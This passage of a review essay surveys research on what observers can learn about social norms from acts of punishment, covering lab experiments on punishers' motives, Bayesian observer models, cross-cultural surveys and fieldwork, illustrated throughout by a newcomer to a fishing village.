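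A second experiment, run online, compared the two considerations directly. Some punishers learned how much of a dollar a player had given them and how much he had given somebody else, either 10 or 50 cents in each case. If the punishers had been enforcing a rule of fair sharing, both decisions should have affected their punishment about equally. But the punishment depended mainly on how the player had treated them. The effect of his treatment of the other person was only a seventh as large and could have been due to chance.

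About a hundred people took part in that condition, so the experiment may have missed a small effect. Punishers who knew only how the player had treated other people did spend more on punishing unfair players. A learner watching them could correctly infer that they thought 10 cents out of a dollar was too little, whether they acted from indignation or from fear for themselves. But once punishers had dealt with the player themselves, their fines mainly reflected those dealings.

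The newcomer should therefore look for a punisher who has never traded, fished or quarrelled with the owner of the net, not just one whom this act did not harm. If he helps to punish the owner, he is unlikely to be settling a private score.

### The case for competition

Raihani and Bshary argue that researchers have paid too little attention to competition. In their view, punishment may benefit the punisher simply by lowering the target's position relative to his own, even if the target behaves no better afterwards. They think the usual explanation, that punishment turns cheats into cooperators, leaves too much out, but they don't claim that competition explains all punishment.

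Punishment often fails to reform anyone. In two-player experiments, whether a defector cooperated in the next round depended on whether his partner had just cooperated, and punishment had no further effect once researchers controlled for this. Defectors were also no more likely to reform when the punisher was strong than when he was weak. In one experiment with larger groups, the threat of punishment increased the number of free riders, although total contributions rose because people already willing to cooperate gave more.

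People also punish when it is too late to change anything. In several experiments, they punished more in the last round than in earlier ones. In an experiment by Bone and Raihani, people preferred fines that made earnings equal. When no fine could do that, they often chose the harshest one, which put them furthest ahead.

Defenders of norm enforcement can accept most of these findings. A person who believes that a free rider deserves to lose money has no reason to stop in the last round or to care whether the free rider reforms. Competition is a poor explanation for the cooperators in Zurich who paid one token to take one away from another player, since this left the gap between the two unchanged. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* re-examines the usual assumption that nobody in a one-round game can be trying to deter or educate. That assumption is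 open to dispute because players may hope that a free rider will behave better with other people outside the laboratory.

Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tested the rival motives more broadly. In their study, 2,010 people in Britain and the United States played six versions of the theft game. In each version, participants decided whether to punish a partner who took 20 pence and whether to punish one who took nothing. The thief ended up poorer than the victim in one version, equal in another and richer in a third. In the other three, a computer decided whether the theft took place, a fine cost the punisher as much as the person punished, or the thief stole from someone other than the participant. Each motive should produce a different pattern of decisions across the six versions.

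| Motive | Whom it predicts people will punish | People who fitted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 873 |
| Making everyone's earnings more equal | Thieves who end up richer than their victims, whoever the victim is | 136 |
| Not falling behind | Thieves who end up richer than the punisher | 129 |
| Enforcing a norm | Every deliberate thief, whoever the victim is | 24 |
| Deterring harm to oneself | Every deliberate thief who robs the punisher | 15 |
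| Revenge | Everyone who gains at the punisher's expense, even if a computer decided | 11 |
| Improving one's relative position | Everyone, thief or not, unless the fine costs both sides the same | 4 |
| Getting ahead | Partners whom the theft has brought level with the punisher | 2 |

*Counts from Claessens and colleagues, both countries combined. Another 816 people fitted no pattern exactly, and nobody punished only the partners who took nothing.*

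Requiring an exact fit is strict, because someone who made an error on one decision in twenty would match their own pattern across all twelve decisions only 54% of the time. In a statistical model that allowed for errors at this rate, never punishing still ranked first and equalising second, followed by norm enforcement and getting ahead.

Strict competitors were very rare, which counts against any claim that punishment is mainly a way to outdo other people. But inequality clearly mattered to participants, as Raihani and Bshary had argued. The small number of norm enforcers is harder to interpret, because Claessens and colleagues counted only people who punished every deliberate theft. Someone who believed in a rule against enriching oneself at another's expense would have punished only the thieves who ended up richer, and the researchers would have classed him as an equaliser. Similarly,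 they would have classed an avenger who blamed people only for what they had chosen to do as a deterrer. The stakes were also tiny, and only 62% of participants believed that their decisions affected real people.

Participants in this study understood their own motives better than the men in Zurich did. Those who said afterwards that they had wanted to enforce a rule, or to equalize earnings, tended to have punished accordingly. The newcomer should therefore listen to the reasons people give her, but check them against whom they have punished and whom they have spared.

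### Punishing on bad information

Most of these experiments gave punishers accurate information about what the target had done. In 2010, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni published a public goods experiment in which players saw unreliable reports of one another's contributions. Players kept punishing even when the reports were worthless. When the reports were wrong often enough, punishment failed to keep contributions high and left groups worse off than they would have been without it.

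In a 2012 experiment by Ambrus and Greiner, the record sometimes wrongly showed that a contributor had given nothing. With these errors, groups that could use ordinary punishment earned less than groups that could not punish, and much harsher punishment only brought earnings back to about the same level.

When nearly everyone in a group contributes, such errors may mean that most of the people who lose money for free riding did nothing wrong. Suppose a record wrongly lists one contributor in ten as a free rider and contains no other errors. If 50 people out of 100 contribute, 55 are listed as free riders, and five of them are innocent. If 90 contribute, 19 are listed, and nine are innocent. If 99 contribute, about 11 are listed, and about ten are innocent.

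Suppose the newcomer knew what everyone had actually given but had never seen the faulty record. She would see contributors losing money and might suspect envy, or a rule against generosity, even though the punishers believed they were fining free riders. To learn the rule, she needs to know what the punisher thought the target had done. If a man cut a net because he wrongly believed its owner had gone out in April, she can still learn from his reason that he thinks boats should stay ashore that month.

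Some punishers know the facts but don't care about intentions. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which people punished bad outcomes caused by good intentions or chance. If villagers cut the net of a man whose boat drifted into closed waters in a storm, they may be lashing out at him for bad luck, or they may be enforcing a rule against entering those waters, whatever the reason. A newcomer could find out by asking the villagers whether they would expect the same treatment if their own boats drifted in.

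### Votes, second opinions and clean hands

Groups can reduce unfair punishment by limiting who may punish and whom they may punish. Raihani and Bshary suggest that such institutions could make punishment better at restoring cooperation, by giving people who only want to get ahead of others fewer chances to punish.

In a 2009 experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman, groups voted on whom their members could punish. No group allowed members to punish high contributors, but most eventually allowed them to punish low contributors, and contributions then rose. Such a vote is more direct evidence of a norm than a fine is, because a resentful player can fine a generous one on his own but needs a majority to make the group allow it. Holding the same vote in Muscat or Athens would help to show whether students there thought generous players deserved fines or whether many were just willing to impose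 them.

Casari and Luini, also in 2009, compared punishment by individuals acting alone with a rule under which a fine took effect only if at least two group members requested it. Groups cooperated more under the second rule. The rule also makes each fine much better evidence that the person fined was free riding. Suppose each of a player's three partners independently asks to fine the player half the time if the player free rides, and one time in ten if the player contributes.

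| Requests needed | Free riders who pay a fine | Contributors who pay a fine | A fine multiplies the odds of free riding by | No fine multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87.5% | 27.1% | 3.2 | 0.17 |
| Two | 50% | 2.8% | 18 | 0.51 |

As the last column shows, half of the free riders go unfined under the stricter rule, so a learner can no longer take the absence of a fine as strong evidence that someone contributed.

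In 2013, Faillo, Grieco and Zarri studied a rule that let players punish only those who had contributed less than they had. This rules out antisocial punishment as Herrmann and colleagues define it.

If a village doesn't have these filters, the newcomer can apply them herself. She could give extra weight to sanctions that two unconnected people support, or to sanctions from people who follow the rule themselves. But the second filter would also discard the demands of hypocrites, which can be evidence of a norm.

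### Enforcing a rule one privately rejects

A vote or a second opinion is good evidence of what people want only if they say in public what they think in private. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy showed in 2009 that people may not. In two experiments, one using a wine tasting and the other an academic text, people who had gone along with the group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter.

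The researchers call this *false enforcement*. They argue that people who conform under pressure worry about looking insincere, and that criticising a dissenter makes them look like true believers. In a third experiment, observers did take enforcement as a sign of real conviction. The critics were not defending a standard they believed in, and neither revenge nor competition for money explains their criticism.

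An observer can look for false enforcement by comparing what people do in public with what they do in private. A false enforcer has no reason to punish when nobody will know, but the men in Crockett and colleagues' experiment paid to punish people even when those people would never find out.

Counting critics is a poor substitute for this comparison, because each person who scolds a dissenter adds to the pressure on everyone else to do the same. Ten scoldings may therefore be little better than one as evidence of what people privately think, but they may still be evidence of a norm. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends partly on what people believe others think they ought to do, and ten villagers can each believe that the other nine want a closed fishing season when none of them does. A newcomer who saw them shout at a man for fishing in April would be right to keep her own boat ashore,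 but wrong to conclude that they want the closed season. If the villagers spoke frankly to one another, they might soon abandon it.

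## Experiments on what observers conclude from punishment

None of the villagers can see why the cutter cut the net, but most of those who hear about it will form an opinion. The newcomer probably interprets punishment much as other people do, so experiments on observers can show her which mistakes she is likely to make. The villagers' opinions also matter because a sanction is legitimate only if the community accepts it, and that depends partly on what they think the cutter's motives were.

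### When observers know almost nothing else

Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2021), in *Crime Because Punishment?*, asked 270 adults to imagine a planet whose inhabitants do two things people on Earth do not, "blicking" and "gomping". Some participants learned only that the aliens punish blicking and do not punish gomping. Of these, 90% thought blicking was morally worse and 92% thought it was more harmful. The results were similar (83% and 88%) among participants who learned instead that the aliens dislike anyone who blicks but not anyone who gomps.

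The remaining participants learned that one act leads to dislike but not punishment, and the other to punishment but not dislike. They split almost evenly over which was morally worse, but 65% thought the punished act was more harmful, and only 19% chose the disliked one. In a second experiment, most participants given the same conflicting information thought the disliked act was more disgusting.

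A newcomer who sees a cut net is likely to assume that its owner hurt somebody, and she may look for a victim who does not exist. She may learn as much from the villagers' cold looks as from the net about whether they think he did wrong.

These participants' inference may have been reasonable. Nobody had told them about feuds or bullies, and they had learned that the punishment was a regular practice, which is much better evidence of a rule than a single incident such as one cut net.

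Punishment had a smaller effect on opinions of real acts. Bregant and colleagues described four illegal acts to 404 people and randomly varied whether they said that most places punish each act or that most do not. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the harm of carrying a switchblade at 47 if they thought it was punished and 35 if they did not. For bringing firewood from another part of the country into a state park, the ratings were 42 and 32. But the information hardly changed what people thought of taking home something their employer planned to throw away, perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

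Children also draw conclusions from the absence of punishment. Bregant and colleagues describe an earlier study in which children aged five to eight imagined a world where nobody ever punishes thieves. The children overwhelmingly said that stealing was not bad in that world.

Punishment may also affect beliefs about how common an act is. Bregant (2018), in *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, told 86 children about a world of triangles who always get punished for punching and never for kicking, or the other way round. She then asked which act happened more. Among children aged three to five, 45% chose the unpunished act, compared with 84% of those aged ten and eleven. The older children seemed to expect punishment to deter the act. Bregant suggests the younger ones may have reasoned that people punish an act because it happens a lot.

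The younger children may have been partly right. If the newcomer sees several cut nets each April, it could be because few boats dare to go out, or because many do and the villagers are busy cutting their nets. She can't tell from the nets alone what most people do, so she should count the boats.

### Inferring the rule and the motive together

*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how observers combine what they see with what they already believe. In this model, observers use *inverse planning*, which means they imagine how someone in authority would choose a punishment, then reason backwards from the actual choice to the motives behind it.

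The imagined authority gives each possible response a score, including doing nothing. Leaving out two constants that scale the terms, the score of a response *p* is

U(p) = a × (effect on the target) + j × (fit between punishment and wrong) + s × (effect on the authority).

The effect on the target is zero if the authority does nothing, and more negative the harsher the punishment. The weight *a* measures how the authority feels about the target, and is positive for a friend, whom the authority would rather spare, and negative for an enemy. The fit is best when the punishment is as severe as the act is wrong, and gets worse if the punishment is too lenient or too harsh. The weight *j* measures how much the authority cares about that fit. The last term is what the authority gains or loses by punishing, and *s* measures how selfish the authority is.

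The observer expects the authority to favour responses with higher scores, but not with perfect consistency. The probability of each response is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the response's score and a larger β means a more consistent authority. When the authority chooses a response, the observer uses Bayes' rule to revise four beliefs together, one about each of the three weights and one about how wrong the act was.

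The earlier odds formula took the background rate as given. Here, the observer also learns about that rate from the sanction, because a biased or greedy authority punishes people for reasons other than a breach.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a village elder takes away a man's net for going out in April. A fair elder would do this with probability 0.8 if going out is wrong and 0.1 if it is harmless. An elder hostile to the men who go out would do it with probability 0.7 in either case. Five observers see the elder take the net, but they start with different beliefs.

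| What the observer thinks beforehand | Belief that the act is wrong | Belief that the elder is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure about both | 50% → 65% | 50% → 39% |
| The elder is probably fair | 50% → 83% | 90% → 85% |
| The elder is probably hostile | 50% → 53% | 10% → 7% |
| The act is almost certainly wrong | 95% → 97% | 50% → 52% |
| The act is almost certainly harmless | 5% → 9% | 50% → 16% |

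An observer who trusts the elder learns a good deal about April fishing, while one who distrusts him learns almost nothing. An observer who is sure that April fishing is harmless mainly learns to distrust the elder. One who is unsure about both the fishing and the elder becomes more suspicious of both, because a hostile elder takes nets more often than a fair one.

### Tests in invented societies

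Radkani and colleagues wrote stories about imaginary societies to control what people believed beforehand. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was, how much Paji cared about justice, how selfish he was and how he felt about Tudo. They did this before learning what Paji chose, and again for each of his three possible choices.

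The first study had 358 participants. Some stories said the authority cared about justice, and some said he did not particularly care. Others described the act as seriously harmful, somewhat harmful or harmless. When people knew nothing about the act but believed the authority was just, they rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if he punished it than if he did nothing, and about 0.6 points more wrong if he punished it harshly rather than mildly.

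When the authority did not particularly care about justice, the difference between punishing and doing nothing shrank to about 0.7 points. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment then failed to communicate wrongness, but by their figures more than half the effect remained. People may have thought that even an indifferent authority would seldom punish somebody for nothing. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *What people learn from punishment* (2023), Radkani and Saxe found a similar pattern among 100 people. Those participants were also much more likely to answer "I don't know" when judging an act from the decisions of an authority who cared little for justice.

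Participants who already had an opinion of the act used it to judge the authority instead. They rated an authority who punished the act about 2.2 points higher for caring about justice than one who did nothing if they believed the act was seriously wrong, and about 1.5 points lower if they believed it was harmless. They also thought that an authority who ignored a serious wrong was biased in the target's favour. Similarly, the newcomer might infer that the elder is biased if he lets his nephew fish all through April.

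In the second study, 535 people read stories in which the authority was the target's ally, the target's competitor or neither. They learned more about how wrong the act was when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass. The effect was clear when they knew nothing about the authority's sense of justice, but only borderline when they knew he was just. In the village, if the owner's best friend cuts his net, spite is an unlikely explanation, so the newcomer has more reason to believe that the owner broke a rule.

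The third study, with 361 people, varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. Participants saw an authority who acted against his own interest as less selfish and somewhat more just. His gain or loss didn't affect how wrong they thought the punished act was, but the stories had already described that act as harmful or harmless, so participants had little left to learn about it. The study therefore doesn't test whether a punisher's profit stops people from learning a norm.

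With settings fitted only to the first study, the model predicted the average changes of belief in the other two. The correlations between predicted and observed changes were 0.87 for wrongness, 0.77 for the authority's sense of justice, 0.90 for his bias and 0.65 for his selfishness. Simpler models did worse, including some that treated a harsh punishment as a direct sign of a serious wrong, whatever the observer believed about the authority. The predictions were for averages across many people, so the fit does not show that every individual reasons this way.

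All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and they reported beliefs about strangers in stories. In every story, the authority caught the target in the act. Participants therefore knew what the target had done and that the authority was responding to it, whereas the newcomer on the beach knows neither. The experiments show how people tell enforcement from bias, but they show little about how people would recognise a mistake. They also did not compare an authority with an ordinary neighbour, or a victim with a bystander.

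### Why one punishment can divide a village

Sensible people can disagree more after seeing the same punishments. In the example of the elder, suppose the two observers start with the same opinion of him, and he then takes the nets of four men who went out in April. The observer who was almost certain that going out in April was wrong is now 62% confident that the elder is fair, while the one who was almost certain that it was harmless is only 8% confident, though neither made an error.

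Radkani and colleagues tested this in a fourth study, in which on each of four days an authority harshly punished a different person for daxing. Beforehand, one group of 57 people had read that daxing was harmful, while another group of 52 had read that the authority was just but knew nothing about daxing. After the four punishments, the two groups gave almost the same average ratings of the act and similar ratings of the authority.

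Fifty-six people who had read that daxing was harmless saw the same four punishments. Afterward, their ratings of the act differed by 2.0 points from those of the group that thought it harmful. The two groups also differed by 1.7 points on whether the authority cared about justice, although neither had known anything about his motives at the start.

People also bring such differences from ordinary life. In the first study, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about deference to authority tended to think, before the punishment, that the authority was just and the act was wrong. The difference between high and low scorers persisted after the authority harshly punished an act described in the story as somewhat wrong. When Radkani and colleagues simulated four more punishments, the disagreement persisted or grew.

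This complicates the newcomer's plan to ask bystanders whether they support the cutter. A man who has always hated April fishing will probably think the cutting was fair, and a man who sees no harm in fishing then will probably think the cutter is a bully. Their answers are useful evidence of what each man already thought about April fishing, but she should not also count them as independent evidence of the cutter's character. She would learn more about the cutter from someone who sees no harm in April fishing but still considers him fair.

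Punishment did not convince people that the act was good in any of these experiments. Radkani and colleagues note that for that to happen, observers would have to believe that the authority benefits from suppressing good acts. Villagers might believe something similar about a stingy neighbour. If everyone knows that he resents generous people and he cuts someone's net, they may think that the net's owner had been giving a lot to the common store.

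### When the punisher has something to gain

A victim has more reasons to punish than a bystander, so observers might learn less from a victim's punishment. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, tested this with two experiments in which students learned that somebody had divided money unfairly. In the first, 122 students read that a player had given away only 20 of 100 points and that someone had then told him he was selfish. The rebuke came from the recipient for half of the students and from a third player who had lost nothing for the rest.

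Students who read the third player's rebuke thought others would give more and would approve of giving more. They also gave more themselves when they later divided points in secret.

| Points out of 100 | Victim's rebuke | Third player's rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| What students thought others would give | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| What students thought others would approve of | 28.0 | 31.9 |
| What students gave | 31.5 | 37.1 |

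*Averages from Chen and colleagues.*

In the second experiment, 120 students learned that either most victims or most third players had paid to fine someone who divided money unfairly. The differences were in the same direction as in the first experiment. In both experiments, how much students gave was related to what they thought others would do, but not clearly to what they thought others would approve of. A newcomer who copies her neighbours' behaviour may therefore follow a norm without having learned that it is a norm.

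Chen and colleagues describe their samples as relatively small. Their experiments show that students learned more from punishment by a bystander than from punishment by a victim. Because no group saw an unfair division go unpunished, the experiments can't show whether students learned anything from punishment by a victim.

Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) made a comparison of this kind in *Norm-signalling punishment*, using a game with 883 people in Britain. One player in each group of three chose between two projects. The shared project paid everyone £8. The exclusive project paid £12 each to him and one other player, but only £6 to the third. Before he chose, another player could announce a £2 fee that each winner would pay if he chose the exclusive project. He would still earn £10 from that project, so the fee was too small to make sharing more profitable.

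In one version, the exclusive project left out the player who could announce the fee, so the fee might protect his own earnings. In the other, it left out a third person, and the player announcing the fee would have to pay it too. Before learning their own role, some participants guessed how appropriate most other people found each project, using a five-point scale. Nosenzo and colleagues measured the stigma of choosing the exclusive project by how much more appropriate the shared one was rated.

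| Whom the fee could protect | Stigma without the fee | Stigma with the fee | Chose to share without the fee | Chose to share with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player who announced it | 1.76 | 0.62 | 47% | 48% |
| A third person | 1.11 | 1.41 | 39% | 55% |

*Figures from Nosenzo and colleagues.*

When the fee protected someone else, it slightly strengthened the apparent rule against choosing the exclusive project, and more people shared. When the fee protected the player who announced it, choosing the exclusive project seemed more acceptable, and sharing did not increase. Of the players choosing a project, 13% shared only if there was no fee when the fee protected the announcer, compared with 4% when it protected someone else.

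Self-serving punishment taught people less in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but here it seems to have made them think the rule was weaker. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the selfish choice as legitimate retaliation against a self-serving fee. Without the fee, a player who could have protected his earnings but chose not to may seem trusting, which may make taking advantage of him look worse than it otherwise would. Some of the drop from 1.76 to 0.62 could reflect the loss of this extra stigma.

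The fee also differs from most sanctions in the village because the player announced it before anyone had acted. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2024) call it a pre-emptive scheme in *The motive matters*, the published version of the study. It is more like a fisherman warning that he will charge anyone who uses his grounds than like someone cutting a net afterwards.

When punishers profit from punishment, it can also be harder to tell whether a particular person broke a rule. In a 2013 experiment by Erte Xiao, described by Nosenzo and colleagues, a third party had to judge whether somebody had lied. The third party could infer less from punishment when the punisher profited from it. This observer was unsure whether the person had lied, whereas in the game with the two projects everyone knew what the player had chosen but not what the norm was. Chen and colleagues, also citing Xiao's work, add that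 profitable punishment can even increase selfish behaviour.

It is reasonable to give less weight to punishment by someone who profits from it, because he has a higher background rate of punishing, as a wronged man does. But the newcomer can give it too little weight. If every man whose fishing grounds suffer in April cuts nets, the villagers may suspect each one of protecting his own catch, yet a man may benefit from a rule that everyone else also supports. She can check by watching what he does when someone fishes early in water he does not use.

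People who are punished also have to interpret the punishment. Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis report in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* that people are more likely to retaliate when they can suspect the punisher of a hidden motive. If the owner of the cut net smashes the cutter's oars, he may accept the closed season but think the cutter used it as an excuse. The newcomer therefore shouldn't assume from his anger that he rejects the rule.

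### Stating the rule

A punisher can try to avoid being suspected of retaliation or aggression by saying what the punishment is for. In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Giulia Andrighetto, Jordi Brandts and colleagues compared material punishment, messages about the norm, and the two together in a cooperation experiment. Cooperation was higher, steadier and less costly when players combined punishment with messages than when they used either alone.

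The experiment measured cooperation, not what an onlooker would have concluded, so better cooperation is only indirect evidence that the norm became clearer. The explanation is still plausible, because a player who receives only a fine may think they should give more, give less or keep out of someone's way, and the message rules out most of these readings.

But a stated reason does not make a punisher trustworthy. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, both groups of students read the same words of reproach, but those who attributed them to the victim expected less generosity from others. The newcomer will probably also expect less generosity if she hears "Nobody fishes in April" from a man who has just lost his best catch. She has less reason to suspect an excuse if she hears it from several people who have lost nothing.

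### Leaders and bullies

Children begin to distinguish authority from intimidation at an early age. In a 2018 study by Francesco Margoni, Renée Baillargeon and Luca Surian, 21-month-old infants watched three characters interact with a fourth. Some infants saw the three respect the fourth character as a leader, while the rest saw a bully whom the three had reason to fear. The fourth character then gave an order and left after the others began to obey.

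Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. Those who had seen a leader looked longer when the others stopped obeying than when they kept obeying, so they apparently expected obedience to continue. Those who had seen a bully looked about equally long at both outcomes. But when the bully stayed in the scene, infants expected the others to obey.

Hart's distinction between rules and threats suggests that the newcomer should look at what people do once the strong man has gone, and the infants' expectations fit this test. They were sensibly uncertain about the absent bully, because people may keep obeying him in case he finds out that they didn't.

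The study shows that infants expect different behaviour from people who respect someone and people who fear him. Because the infants had already seen how others treated the leader or the bully, the study does not show that they could tell from a single act of punishment which of the two carried it out. The newcomer on her third morning lacks that kind of background.

### Punishers who know that people are watching

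If observers judge punishers by their motives, punishers have a reason to care about the impression they make. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, modelled a punisher who considers both the direct consequences of punishing and the impression he will make. His score for each action includes the probability that it will create the impression he wants, multiplied by how much he cares about his audience.

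A punisher who wants to look unselfish may be more willing to punish when it costs him more, because paying shows that he is unselfish. He may be less willing when offered a reward, because he might seem to be doing it for the money.

Radkani and colleagues' 2022 paper applies the model to experiments by other researchers. In one, by Batistoni and colleagues, people could pay to punish a player who had treated a stranger unfairly. They punished more often and more harshly when watched by someone who would later decide whether to trust them with money. In another, by Jordan and Rand, people who were being watched punished less if they had first had a chance to help someone at their own expense, which is another way to look unselfish. Tage Rai found that people were less willing to punish for a small reward than for none, although a very large reward restored their willingness.

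The model reproduces these patterns, but Radkani and colleagues chose its settings by hand rather than searching for the best fit. It therefore shows that concern for reputation could explain the findings, but doesn't rule out other explanations. Radkani and colleagues also found no experiment that changed only how much a punisher must sacrifice, so the prediction that a greater sacrifice encourages punishment remains untested.

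The newcomer has treated a large sacrifice by the punisher as a sign that the punisher is not trying to get ahead. It still suggests that he isn't after money or fish, but he may want a good reputation. If he gives up a morning's fishing to haul an offender's boat ashore while the whole village watches, he may care more about the audience than about the closed season. Even so, he would be unlikely to try to impress people this way unless he thought they disapproved of fishing in April. Punishing the offender in public is therefore fairly good evidence of what he believes his neighbours want, but weak evidence of his own convictions.

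### Acquiring a punisher's preferences

An observer can also come to share the preferences of the person she is watching. Psychologists have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Participants first responded to offers for themselves and, like most people in such experiments, often rejected offers that gave them too little but seldom rejected those that gave them more than half.

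Next, they accepted or rejected offers on behalf of another person and learned after each decision what that person would have preferred. Some decided for a person who disliked only low offers, and others for a person who disliked any unequal offer, including one that gave him 90% of the money.

When participants went back to deciding for themselves, those who had decided on behalf of someone who disliked all inequality rejected generous offers more often than before and rated such offers as less fair. Rejecting an offer of 90% cost them nine times as much as it cost the proposer. Participants who had decided on behalf of someone who disliked only low offers did not reject generous offers more often.

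They also seem to have learned how the other person felt about inequality, not just which offers to reject. A model in which they worked this out gradually explained their decisions better than models in which they learned a separate response to each kind of offer.

These participants carried out the other person's wishes and saw his ratings of fairness, so the experiment doesn't show that the newcomer would come to dislike generosity just by seeing one net cut. But if she worked on the cutter's boat all season, listened to him complain about people who give too much and helped him deal with them, she might come to share his opinion. She would then have picked up one man's preference, which others in the village may not share. If a second newcomer arrived the next year and asked her and the cutter about the common store, both would give the same answer, and the second newcomer might mistake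 his resentment for two independent opinions.

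## Surveys, fieldwork and online records of everyday sanctions

The newcomer is less likely to mistake one man's opinion for the village's if she knows how villagers in general think people should treat an offender. Researchers have surveyed people's views on this in dozens of countries. Anthropologists have recorded how people mock, fine, beat and avoid one another in ordinary life, and websites keep records of millions of small sanctions.

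### Who should punish, and how

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural Universals and Cultural Differences in Meta-Norms about Peer Punishment*, showed students in eight countries animations in which either one peer or the whole group punished someone for taking too much from a common resource. Students in every country preferred punishment by the group. Molho and colleagues suggest that observers assume a group acts in the group's interest, but may suspect a lone punisher of selfishness or aggression.

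Students in three Western countries and Japan took a relatively negative view of punishers compared with people who did not punish, while students in Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China were more neutral. So if the villagers turn cold towards the net-cutter, the newcomer can't conclude that the owner did nothing wrong. The villagers may agree that the owner broke the closed season and still dislike people who punish others on their own initiative. The newcomer should check whether they have turned cold towards the owner too.

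*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021) reports a larger survey, in which 22,863 people, mostly students, rated ten kinds of behaviour, such as depleting a common resource, singing in a library and listening to music on headphones at a funeral. They also rated four responses to each: an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person in future and doing nothing. The researchers measured approval of physical confrontation separately, from two scenarios in which someone used it.

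| Response | Average approval, from 0 to 5 | Correlation with approval of the original act | Correlation with a country's median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Angry remark | 2.61 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | −0.67 | 0.58 |
| Avoidance | 2.02 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | not measured | −0.67 |

*Figures from the 57-country survey. The third column averages the correlations found within each country. The rating for physical confrontation is not directly comparable with the others.*

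Almost everywhere, the worse people thought an act was, the more they approved of responding with an angry remark, gossip or avoidance. All three therefore express disapproval, and the newcomer can learn from any of them. But people liked the angry remark best in only 26 countries, and in the other 31 they preferred doing nothing. Their favorite sanction was gossip in 17 of those 31 countries and avoidance in Thailand.

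Countries that approved more of physical confrontation also tended to approve more of avoidance (a correlation of 0.56) and less of gossip (−0.72). The researchers had adjusted everyone's ratings to the same overall average, which makes such correlations somewhat more negative, but probably not enough to explain the strong negative correlation with gossip. People also said they used a response more often in countries that approved of it more.

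A country's preferences were much the same whether the offender had depleted a shared resource or merely behaved oddly. The newcomer could therefore learn the village's meta-norms from trivial incidents, such as how people treat a man who sings at a funeral, before she needs them to interpret a cut net. National figures may not apply to a fishing village, though, because the researchers recruited mainly in cities with universities.

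### Reading one sanction by local custom

Suppose the customary response to an offender is shouting in one village and avoidance in another. In each village, a breach leads to the customary response with probability 0.3 and to the other response with probability 0.02. People may also shout at a man or avoid him for unrelated reasons, each with probability 0.05.

The newcomer starts from even odds that there is a closed season. If she sees people shout at a man who went out in April, the earlier odds formula raises those odds by a factor of 6.7 in the first village, which takes her belief to 87%, but only by 1.4 in the second, which takes it to 58%. If nobody shouts at him, her belief falls to 41% in the first village but hardly changes in the second, because nobody there would have shouted anyway.

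Many communities may prefer gossip, which is hard for a newcomer to observe because people tend to gossip with those they trust. She could live in such a village for months, see no sanctions and conclude that it has no rules. Inaction is also weak evidence that people approve of a small breach, since it was the most approved response in more than half of the countries. People approved less of inaction when the breach was more serious, so ignoring a theft is stronger evidence of approval than ignoring a song.

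### Victims, bystanders and officials

Who usually punishes also varies between societies. Molho and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared punishment in at least two societies. They distinguished revenge by victims, intervention by third parties and sanctions by people who represent an institution. In one of these studies, Benjamin Enke used survey data from 76 countries to examine how strongly societies organise life around kinship, for example through clans and cousin marriage. Where kinship mattered more, people relied more on punishment by victims than by third parties. Children of immigrants from such countries showed the same preference.

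The newcomer has learned to trust an uninvolved punisher more than a wronged one. In a village organised around clans, this could lead her to dismiss most real enforcement, because everyone may expect the victim to act and think it rude for anyone else to interfere. She could still compare how different victims respond. If people from several families respond to the same act in the same way, and their neighbours approve, she has evidence of a rule even though no third party punished anyone.

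The evidence on community size is less consistent. In experiments in twelve societies, larger communities had more third-party punishment but about the same amount of punishment by victims. But in a study of children aged five to eight, those from larger communities were less likely to object when another child broke the rules of a game.

In fieldwork among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that age-mates may beat warriors who desert a raid or behave like cowards in it. This enforcement looks violent but is widely accepted. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* cites the research as evidence that community sanctions sustain cooperation in war.

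An outsider who saw several men beating another might think they were bullying him, and some of the men may well be angry that he put them in danger. To recognize the beating as enforcement, she would need to know that he had fled the raid, that others who fled were treated the same way, and that people who had not been on the raid thought he deserved it.

Court hearings can make the history of a dispute public. *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner, 2020) describes 333 cases heard in the village courts of the Enga, who farm in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. The courts meet outdoors in front of 30 to 200 people or more, and a case takes one to three hours. Both sides tell their stories, others give their opinions, and a panel of magistrates decides on a settlement. A learner in the crowd would hear what the accused had done, which rule people thought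 it broke and whether they considered the settlement fair.

A learner who looked only for punishment could go wrong, because the courts concentrate on making amends to the victim and third parties rarely punish the wrongdoer. These third parties often help him pay the compensation so that he can return to ordinary life. Villagers who contribute money on behalf of a thief may be upholding the rule by making sure that the victim is paid, though an observer might think they approve of theft. People who offend repeatedly receive less and less help, so a learner can detect disapproval by noticing when the help stops.

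The Enga also show why an old rule may go unenforced. Men once had to help defend their clan, but guns have made fighting much more destructive, and people are gradually accepting that many men refuse to fight. A newcomer who saw nobody punish a man for refusing might think the village had never had the rule, or had excused him because of his family. She could check by asking older people what would have happened to him thirty years ago.

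### What 308 conversations revealed

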